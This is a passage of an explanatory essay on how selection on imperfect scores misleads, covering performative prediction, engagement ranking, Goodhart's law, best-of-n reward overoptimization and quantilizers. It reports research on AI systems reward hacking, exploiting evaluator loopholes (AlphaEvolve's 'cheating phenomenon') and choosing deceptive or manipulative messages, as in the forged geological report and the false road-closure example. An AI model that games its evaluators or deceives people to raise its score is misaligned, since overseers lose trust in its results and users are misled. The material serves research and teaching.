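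The two rankers still differ. One that aims at four weeks of behavior would put the alarming article first on the first day, giving up some clicks now for more searches later. The click predictor never gives up clicks for later searches, and its ranking changes only after the audience has already shifted.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) modeled this situation mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When predictions change the data in this way, companies usually retrain, fitting a new model to data that the last one helped produce.

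A simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues uses a biased coin. The coin lands heads 70 percent of the time if the forecast is 50 percent, and every 10 points added to the forecast raise the chance of heads by 2 points. A forecaster trained on flips made under the 50 percent forecast predicts 70 percent, and the coin then lands heads 74 percent of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 74 percent, which raises the chance of heads to 74.8 percent. The process settles at 75 percent, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, because further retraining doesn't change the forecast.

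The stable forecast is accurate, but it doesn't have the smallest possible error. If one scores each forecast on the flips it brings about, the best one is 83.3 percent. The coin then lands heads only 76.7 percent of the time, so the forecast is off by almost 7 points. But the coin is now more lopsided and so easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. A criterion that includes the forecast's effects rewards exaggeration here, whereas retraining does not.

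The gap between the two forecasts depends on how strongly the coin responds. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the measure of error has a suitable shape and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. If one of their conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the best-scoring one, so when the model has little influence on the data, it matters less which one engineers aim for.

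Moritz Hardt, one of the co-authors, has since studied strong influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. Watch time is then the sum of a stable part, such as the video's quality, and a part that grows with the forecast:

$$\text{watch time} = s + \beta \times \text{forecast}.$$

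For a video with $s = 2$ minutes and $\beta = 0.5$, a first forecast of 10 minutes leads people to watch for 7. The next forecast is then 7, followed by 5.5, 4.75 and so on towards 4. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, also towards 4. An engineer who overwrites the forecast partway through only delays this result. The ranker, the viewers and the retraining together therefore form an optimizing system in Flint's sense, although a single ranked list does not. The 4 minutes follow from the quality of the video and the strength of the platform's influence, and nobody chose them as a target.

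If $\beta$ is the same for all videos, retraining inflates every forecast by the same factor and the order still reflects quality. But $\beta$ may differ between videos. The forecast for a second video with $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.7$ settles at 5 minutes and overtakes the first, because its viewers respond more to promotion. Without anyone planning it, retraining favors videos whose viewers are easiest to influence, much as a criterion that rewards changing people would.

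Hardt shows that a penalty on large forecasts can control the effect. If the penalty has the same weight as the squared error, the two videos' forecasts settle at 1.33 and 1.15 minutes. Both are far too low, but the better video ranks first again. Engineers can also measure the influence directly. The forecasts fall from 10 to 7 to 5.5, and the second drop is half the first, so $\beta$ is 0.5 and the stable part is 7 − 0.5 × 10 = 2 minutes. This calculation fails if the influence changes between rounds, as people's response to a platform well might.

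### Selecting among rankers

In the examples so far, a click predictor shifts its audience but, by design, gains nothing from doing so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning program will start to exploit such shifts. They point out that a recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting users better or by changing the user base so that it is easier to predict. In their terms, an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the program learns as though the incentive were absent.

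In one of their two very simple tests, a program predicts two random numbers that scatter around zero, so the best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. That guess makes the program less accurate now but more accurate later.

The other test is a game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its current-round score, so the intended behavior is never to cooperate.

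Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often failed. A learner that has been cooperating in the game tends to be in a good position when the method compares scores, so it gets copied. The reward had not changed, and each learner still trained only on the current round.

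This behavior can also arise without an outer loop of this kind. Q-learning, a simple method that uses no population, kept cooperating in three of five runs. A learner that seldom changes its move usually cooperates just after it has cooperated, so it receives the good results of the earlier move while making the current one, and it wrongly credits the current move.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Each type of user had interests and a degree of loyalty to the service. Seeing an article raised interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, each with 20 learners, and 20 matching trials without it.

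Accuracy rose faster with population-based training than with ordinary training. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests drifted further overall. The user base usually collapsed to a single type after a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy, and below that level population-based training produced less drift.

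The simulation assumes that articles change people, and the audience shifted in the ordinary trials too. But it also shows that selecting among rankers by plain accuracy can favor the ones that shift their audience more. None of the networks contained a model of future users or a plan for them. In 2013 Yudkowsky was nervous about systems that try out policies and keep whichever works best, and the simulation is a small, harmless example. An A/B test on how many users return has a similar structure, except that engineers do the copying.

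As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment in the future benefited a different learner. This brought behavior close to normal in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Experiments with biased search results

The best-known experiments on how much search rankings can change real people date from 2015. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson described five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, searched for information on a mock search engine, and answered again. Everyone in a study had access to the same pages, but the order favored one candidate in some groups and an opponent in others.

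According to the published summary, biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, and by much more in some groups. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig objected to how the researchers calculated these figures. She explains in *Watching the watchers* that they added up the votes each candidate gained in the group whose ranking favored that candidate, then divided by the number of people who had supported those candidates beforehand. But a real search engine could favor only one side at a time.

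The Indian study was the most realistic, because it took place just before an actual election. In groups of 709, 688 and 753 people, the favored candidates gained 29, 16 and 32 votes. By the researchers' measure, this is 10.6 percent, or 19.8 percent after they left out people who had moved away from the favored candidate. As a share of everyone in each group, the gain was about 2 to 4 percent. Epstein often cited a figure of 80 percent, but it came from one of many subgroups, and one of them can show a large effect by chance. Zweig still accepted that the order of results had an effect, and a 2 percent gain can decide a close election.

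Later experiments by Epstein and colleagues found effects of similar size on the same kind of measure. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments on the 2015 British election with 3,600 people from 39 countries. Votes for the favored candidate rose by 39.0 percent, compared with 37.1 percent in the earlier study. A banner warning that the results were biased cut the rise to 22.1 percent, labels on each result cut it to 13.8 percent, and only alternating the results between the candidates removed it.

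*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested topics other than elections on 1,137 Americans who said they had no strong views. After people searched, the number holding the view favored by the biased results rose by 25.0 percent for artificial intelligence, 30.9 percent for fracking and 17.8 percent for the origins of homosexuality. On artificial intelligence, the number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people in the two biased groups, an increase equal to 13 percent of the people in those groups.

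All of these studies measured opinions right after a single search on a mock engine. They are good evidence that the order of results affects the opinions of undecided people. But the researchers arranged the pages themselves, using ratings of which side each page favored, so the results don't show what a search engine trained on clicks would rank first.

### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues studied a ranker already in use, Twitter's engagement-based algorithm. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then answered questions about every tweet in random order, without being told which set it came from.

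The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and readers felt worse about that side afterwards (0.17). Overall, readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly better (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than the recent political tweets (0.18). According to earlier experiments at Twitter, the same algorithm kept people on the platform longer. Ranking by predicted engagement therefore produced a different list from ranking by what people say they want.

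Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets each person said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Ranking by stated wishes instead of clicks therefore distorts the list in a different way.

The audit compares lists at one moment, so it can't show whether the algorithm picked angry tweets because its users already reacted to them or because months of its own choices had taught them to. According to the paper, the algorithm may also have influenced whom people followed and what writers posted, which would affect both lists.

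In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed real feeds to study the effect on readers. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behavior. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts far down the feed in one experiment and adding more of them in another. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

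People who saw less of this material rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare these shifts to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be as small as 0.15 degrees. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Three in four participants noticed no effect on their use of X.

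Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on polarization from switching to a chronological feed. This is compatible with the result from Piccardi and colleagues, because they targeted the posts most likely to divide people, while a chronological feed makes many small changes.

The experiments also bear on whether an engagement-based ranker would gain from making its users more hostile. Neither produced a significant change in visits, time spent, reposts or likes. Likes did fall from 4.96 to 4.15 percent of posts in the experiment that reduced hostile material, and rose from 4.48 to 5.46 percent in the one that increased it, so a larger study might find a small effect. Over one week, though, a ranker that made people colder towards the other party would have gained little or no engagement on these measures.

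None of these studies shows a ranker planning to influence anyone. Researchers chose the biased order in the search experiments and decided how to change the feeds on X, while the Twitter audit recorded what an engagement predictor selected. Evidence of planning would look more like the trade-off in Krueger and colleagues' tests, with a ranker that repeatedly gives up immediate engagement and gains from doing so only after its users have changed.

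## How hard the system selects: strong selection on an imperfect score

Every score in the cases so far is an estimate, whether it comes from a map, a chess evaluation or users' clicks. Errors in these estimates do little harm when a program compares three options. When it compares thousands, it is likely to return one it has badly overrated, even if the program has no goal in the world and nobody acts on its output.

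### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a program scores 100 equally good options, each with a true value of zero. Each score contains a normally distributed random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so no score is biased. The program returns the option with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the winner's score is on average about 2.5 points too high.

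Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which the highest-scoring of three equally good options is overestimated by 0.85 on average.

If the options' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, a high score is partly luck and partly merit. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the winner of 100 scores about 1.41 × 2.5 = 3.5. Merit and luck contribute equally to the variance, so the winner's expected true value is half its score, or about 1.8. In general, if values and errors are independent, normally distributed and average zero,

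$$E[\text{true value} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}},$$

where $V$ stands for variance.

| Options compared | Winner's score if all are equally good | Winner's score if true values vary | Winner's true value if they vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

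The last column keeps rising, so comparing more options still leads to better choices, but believing the score causes harm. A company that spends 3 points to carry out the top-scoring of 100 plans, because it scored 3.5, will lose about 1.2 points on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures, but expected disappointment still shrank as the options' true values moved further apart.

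The remedy is to shrink each score towards the average before comparing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did the blogger in an article a year later. This method uses all the options' scores together to estimate how much the options really differ. If every score is equally noisy, shrinking corrects how good we expect each option to be without changing the ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, it can also change which option wins. For example, if the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, an option that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.0 and so wins.

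### Four ways for a score to fail

Shrinking works if the errors are as large among the top scorers as everywhere else. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, covers the other cases. It is usually stated as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

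Regressional failure is another name for the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches candidates unlike those people used to check the measure. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so someone who uses it to compare storms will misjudge the strongest ones.

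In causal failure, somebody changes the measure, or something connected with it, in a way that breaks the measure's link to the goal. A teacher who alters students' grades raises the grades without teaching the students anything. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention windmills, which can change the wind speeds their builders relied on.

Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

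A program that only compares candidates and displays the winner can have regressional and extremal failures, because selection alone can cause them. Causal failure requires an action, such as drivers filling the road that a planner recommended. Adversarial failure requires a second party, such as a website owner who stuffs a page with popular search terms. The website owner is the agent in that case, whether or not the search engine is one too.

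El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when too much optimization is merely useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They proved that the difference depends on the tail of the score's errors, meaning the probability of extreme ones.

For example, suppose one output in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points to its score. The chance that the winner is a buggy output is 1 percent with 10 candidates, 10 percent with 100, 63 percent with 1,000 and almost 100 percent with 10,000. If buggy outputs are of average quality, a buggy winner is no better than an output picked at random. If they are worse than average, picking at random would be better. An engineer who tested the program with 10 candidates would probably not have seen the problem. *Embedded Agency* also treats extremal failure as harder to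 anticipate than regressional failure, because the change can come suddenly.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Language models make it easy to vary the strength of selection and observe the effect. In best-of-n, a base model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model is a second network, trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The base model doesn't change, so $n$ alone sets the strength of selection.

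Researchers measure how far selection moves the output from the base model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and then averages over the answers that the new procedure returns. To work this out for best-of-n, let $u$ be the share of the base model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

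$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 16$, the distance is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for $n = 1{,}000$ it is about 5.9 nats. These are maximums, because ties between answers reduce the distance.

The density never exceeds $n$, so best-of-16 makes any answer at most 16 times as likely as it was before selection. The formula also doesn't depend on how good the score is, so a reward model that ranked answers in an arbitrary fixed order would shift the output distribution just as far as a perfect one. Similarly, the best of 100 options counts as about 6.6 bits in Yudkowsky's measure whether the score is good or bad.

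### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how this movement affects quality. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by a small model's score and checked them with the large model.

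The true reward first rose and then fell as selection became stronger. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the results for best-of-n fit the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, chosen only for illustration, the true reward gains 0.90 points at $n = 16$, peaks at 1.00 near $n = 150$ and is back down to 0.66 at $n = 60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula with data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000, so its success there was a real prediction.

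If the small models' errors had been independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would have kept rising, as it does in the table of options. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which is true within its training data, and then give higher scores to answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more training data made the fall smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

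When the language model itself was trained by reinforcement learning, the true reward again rose and then fell, but along a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so KL distance is a poor way to compare the strength of different selection methods.

The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues did not think these models could actively manipulate the reward model, and they warned that their formulas might break down for models that could. The experiments also leave out the gap between people's judgments and what people really want, because a network supplied the judgments.

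### Reward hacking at inference time

Reward hacking means getting a higher score by exploiting the score's flaws. Best-of-n can do this at inference time, with no further training. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter language model three sets of questions with known answers. For each question, they used a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers, then counted how often the chosen answer was correct.

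| Questions | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 | At 512 with caution added | At 512 with caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Their remedy, "caution," uses a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal values on ordinary answers. The network makes larger mistakes on unusual answers, and the program lowers each answer's score according to the size of the mistake. Every figure improved, but on BigBench-Hard the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most ordinary answer. The reward model had lowered accuracy from 17 percent to under 2 percent. The test used small models, and with a stronger reward model accuracy would presumably peak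 at a larger number of candidates.

An imperfect score can also be useless without being harmful. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered each of 512 GSM8K questions 32 times. A verifier that made no mistakes found a right answer for 77.2 percent of the questions, which was every question that had one among its 32 answers. The researchers then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Accuracy dropped to 53.1 percent with a tenth of the verdicts flipped, 28.7 percent with three tenths, and 21.1 percent with half, which was no better than not selecting at all. A verifier that checked only an answer's format got 21.3 percent.

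A 10% error rate in the verdicts lowers the success rate so much because right answers can be rare. If 8 of the 32 answers are right, about 7 right answers and 2 wrong ones pass, and a random pick among these is right about three times in four. If only one answer is right, about 3 wrong ones pass as well, and the success rate is about a quarter. A noisy verifier therefore does the most harm on hard questions, where a user most wants a strong search.

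Engineers might be able to stop at the peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the strength of selection there the "hacking threshold". They argue that for best-of-n and some similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, which would make the peak easy to find.

They state this result for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose answers are good if their scores lie between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and worthless otherwise. The chance of returning a good answer is 30 percent for a single answer, 33 percent for the best of 2, 4 percent for the best of 10 and 63 percent for the best of 1,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The result holds if an answer's quality changes direction at most once as its score rises. Without that condition,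 tests with small $n$ cannot rule out a second change of direction at larger $n$.

Their method for finding the threshold needs the true quality of a sample of answers, which is often impractical to measure. But the method can help. In one test, they made the score misleading for only the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. A softer rule, which favors high scores but sometimes returns a lower one, then got about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n when there were about 50 or more candidates.

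Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the limit to how much people have told the reward model. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the KL distance, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. While $K$ is the smaller of the two terms, stronger selection can help. Once $K$ is larger, more selection adds nothing at best, and the proxy may become misleading. More data raises the limit very slowly. Raising it by about 41 percent requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

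Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. A network with 70 billion parameters, rather than people, supplied the comparisons, so the test shares the main limitation of the 2022 experiment.

### Searches that exploit their evaluators

A search can find a flaw in its evaluator even if nothing in the program represents that flaw. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using an evolutionary search, which keeps the best-scoring designs and varies them, to produce an electronic circuit that oscillates. One successful circuit was a radio receiver that picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

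The search tested real circuits on a laboratory bench, so its candidates could make use of anything in the room, whereas a route planner's candidates are only paths on a stored map. The winning circuit had no model of the computers or of the test, and the search only compared measurements. Even so, the design depended on something the engineers had not considered part of the problem, and it would presumably have stopped working in a room without computers.

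Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe similar trouble with a far more capable search. They gave 67 mathematical problems to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. The user supplies an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a candidate program and gives the result a numerical score. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. Each program is usually itself a search with a time limit of, say, 100 seconds, so one request to the language model can lead to millions of candidate constructions.

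AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several. But the mathematicians observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes came from checking a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere. Others came from using cheap, unreliable language models for part of the evaluation.

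As an example of the first kind, suppose a problem asks for a function that never drops below zero, and the evaluator checks 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that dips below zero only between those points will pass, and if the dips improve its score, it can beat every valid solution. Someone who tried a few dozen ordinary functions would be unlikely to find one whose dips all fall between the points, but a search through millions can reach one in small steps that each raise the score.

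AlphaEvolve is a less pure case than the radio circuit. Georgiev and colleagues call it a coding agent, and the language model inside it might sometimes write a loophole into a program on purpose. Their report doesn't establish whether this happens. The selection process would keep the loophole whether or not it was deliberate, because the evaluator scores only the result.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the "quantilizer" to limit this kind of damage. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash. Listing everything that such a goal should include may be impossible, so a quantilizer limits how far the system can move from behavior that people already trust.

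1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trades that careful human brokers make.
2. Rank these actions by the score.
3. Keep the top fraction $q$, for example the top 1 percent.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $P(a)$ is the trusted probability of an action, $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability and $H(a)$ the harm, which cannot be negative, then

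$$\sum_a Q(a) H(a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a P(a) H(a).$$

Suppose one in a million of the brokers' trades causes a crash. In the worst case, all of these trades are in the top 1 percent that the quantilizer chooses from, so its risk of causing a crash is at most one in ten thousand. This bound holds even though nobody has identified the dangerous trades. A program that always picked the top-scoring trade would cause a crash every time if that trade were one of them.

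Best-of-100 has the same bound, since it makes no output more than 100 times as likely. The quantilizer selects higher-scoring actions under that bound, because its average pick is at the 99.5th percentile of the trusted actions, compared with about the 99th for best-of-100. The bound is also somewhat reassuring about best-of-$n$, which cannot make a very rare disaster common unless $n$ is very large. As the results of Yu and colleagues show, it protects much less against ordinary wrong answers, because these are already common.

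Quantilizing lowers performance. If scores follow a normal distribution, an action from the top 1 percent scores on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million scores about 4.9. A smaller $q$ narrows this gap but weakens the protection in proportion. When $q$ is one in a million, the bound in the example is a probability of 1, which is no protection. A quantilizer also can't find a brilliant plan that the trusted people would never come up with.

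The bound depends on the trusted distribution being as safe as people think. If the brokers cause a crash with one trade in a thousand, the bound is 10 percent. The program must also be able to draw from that distribution, and a network trained to imitate the brokers may differ from them in the rare cases that matter here.

Repetition also adds risk. After 1,000 separate choices, the chance of at least one crash could be almost 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the brokers. If a program applies the method separately to each of two steps in a plan, the factor of 100 becomes 10,000. And a trade that is harmless when one firm makes it may do harm when a thousand firms use the same quantilizer.

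### Turner's argument against maximizing a grader's score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued more generally in 2022 against building a system that searches for the plan a grader will rate highest. The grader might be a person, a network that imitates a person, or a component of the system itself.

His example is a system meant to produce diamonds. The grader is an intelligent person's best guess at how many diamonds a plan would produce. Suppose the best honest plan would yield 1,000 diamonds, and the person estimates this correctly. The set of all possible plans may also include one with a forged geological report so convincing that the person predicts a million. The system will choose that plan because it has the higher rating.

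Turner concluded that such a system is aligned with the grader's evaluations and not with diamonds. Its safety requires the grader to judge every possible plan well, while the system uses all its ability to find the plan with the highest rating, whether or not the rating is deserved. A stronger search makes this worse. He thought designers should avoid setting a system's search against its grader. People who want to earn a million dollars don't normally look for the plan that would best convince them they had earned it, so a system could in principle also want diamonds without trying to maximize its own estimate of them.

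One commenter in the discussion argued that when there is no good behavior to copy and the system can't practice millions of times, it has to predict the results of different plans and choose by some learned estimate of their value. The commenter accepted that Goodhart failures were the main threat but wasn't convinced that such a system is hard to align, and mentioned programs that play Go.

Board games partly support the reply, since Stockfish plays superbly with an imperfect evaluation function. But its search can test a promising move against the opponent's responses, and no legal chess move can contain a forged report. A written plan can contain one, and it can't be tested in the same way. Turner's argument is strongest for a powerful search over texts that a person will judge, the kind of search Karnofsky's general adviser would run. It is weaker for best-of-16, since an ordinary language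 model would have to produce the forgery by chance in one of 16 attempts.

### Are these failures agent-like?

Most of the failures in these examples, such as an overrated plan, a well-formatted wrong answer or a function that dips below zero between two test points, are errors that aren't directed at any goal. They differ from ordinary errors because selection makes them systematic. The program may return more of them as it searches harder, and each one has the best score of the candidates it considered.

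They also don't resist repair the way an agent might. A mathematician who finds a loophole can tighten the evaluator and run the search again. The new run may find another loophole, but nothing in the old run hid the first one or tried to stop the evaluator from being changed.

The radio circuit is closer to the border, since it reached its score by using its surroundings in a way nobody asked for. But it affected no one, and its receiver only helped it pass the test. The forged geological report, by contrast, deceives a person by means nobody requested, and it scores high because of the deception. That is agent-like risk, even if the program only compared texts and displayed the winner. Exploiting a stored formula produces a wrong answer, but when a person's reaction supplies the score, an output can win by changing what that person believes.

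## Advice scored by its effect on the reader

In Turner's example, the forged geological report is chosen because a person's rating supplies the score. A route planner that only displays messages can end up choosing false statements in the same way, with no change to its search loop, if its score measures drivers' reactions instead of the routes.

### One loop with two different scores

Suppose route R takes 30 minutes and route S takes 40. When the planner reports these times and recommends R, half the drivers take R and half take S. When it falsely reports that S is closed, they all take R.

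One version of the planner scores routes. It compares 30 minutes with 40, chooses R, and passes it to a fixed display routine that shows both routes with their true times. The calculation doesn't include the drivers' reactions, so a false report would not improve any route's score.

Another version scores messages by the average travel time it predicts for the drivers who read them. The honest message gets 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 35 minutes and the false one gets 30, so the program displays the false one.

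Both programs run in tool mode, predict correctly, and pick the candidate with the lowest predicted time. Nobody programmed the message-scoring version to deceive, and its code doesn't treat true and false statements differently. It still shows agent-like risk, because the message it picks helps bring about early arrival by a means nobody asked for.

An engineer could add a penalty of 10 minutes for any message that contains a false statement. The lie would then score 40, and the program would pick the honest message over it. But suppose a third message says only, in red, that drivers on S lose ten minutes, and leaves out that S passes the school. If 80 percent of drivers then take R, the message scores 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32, and the program picks it. The message is true, but the program chose it for its influence on drivers. Some of the drivers who switched from S may have been going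 to pick up a child, and the score counts their switch as a gain of ten minutes.

### What the prediction step predicts

Karnofsky's 2011 program passes each possible action to a function that predicts the outcome. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* pointed out that this doesn't specify whether the function should predict what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the computer outputs it.

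The difference is easier to see in a formula. Let $V(a)$ be the value of the result if people take action $a$, and let $P(a \mid m)$ be the share of readers who take it after seeing message $m$. If the message affects the result only through the action people choose, its value is

$$W(m) = \sum_a P(a \mid m)\, V(a).$$

The planner that scores routes compares values of $V$, while the one that scores messages compares values of $W$ and can improve $W$ by changing what people decide ($P$).

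A designer often has good reason to include the reader's response when scoring advice, but doing so can reward deception. Suppose an hour of daily exercise would lower a patient's blood pressure by 8 points and a ten-minute walk by 3. If one patient in ten follows advice to exercise and six in ten follow advice to walk, the average reduction is 0.8 points for the exercise advice and 1.8 for the walking advice. Many doctors would recommend the walk. But a program that chose advice by the same average would score higher by falsely telling patients they had a heart defect, if the scare made nine in ten exercise for an hour a day, because the average reduction would then be 7.2 points.

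The commenter also raised the possibility that the program draws conclusions from the fact that people eventually take the action. If drivers use S mostly at night, records may show that they arrive in 25 minutes. A planner that treats these records as the effect of choosing S will recommend S at rush hour. The commenter thought running the system as a tool would not remove any of these problems.

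In his emails with Tallinn, Karnofsky defended the prediction step against a different danger, that the computer would interfere with the world while calculating. Manipulation came up only briefly. In the last round of the published emails, Tallinn summarized Karnofsky's position as requiring an AGI free of side effects, including "manipulative answers." Karnofsky replied that the summary might be close enough for their purposes.

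Tallinn had also suggested that a Google Maps AGI would be safe only if it were well below human level in some crucial respect, such as predicting people. Karnofsky answered that precise prediction of people might be impossible at any level of intelligence, since people can't precisely predict what an insect will do. This may be true, but the message-scoring planner doesn't have to predict any particular driver. It needs only the 50 and 100 percent figures, which a company could estimate by showing each message to a few hundred people.

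In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, commenters disagreed about whether a program would take its own influence into account by accident. One argued that programmers would have to add this behavior deliberately, because a tool would normally choose an answer separately from how to present it. Another replied that a general predictor might include its own output by default, because that output is an ordinary part of the world and the predictor has plenty of data about it. The first commenter thought this was circular, since the program would need to know its answer before working out the answer's effect, but was less sure after further thought.

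A loop like Karnofsky's avoids the circularity because the program can treat each candidate answer as a hypothesis and predict what would happen if it were displayed. The programmer decides which hypothesis to test. That decision is less explicit with a learned predictor. If its training data record which advice people saw and what happened next, as a search engine's click records do, the predictor may learn the effect of displaying an answer when its designers wanted the effect of following it.

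### The patient who asks for the cheapest cure

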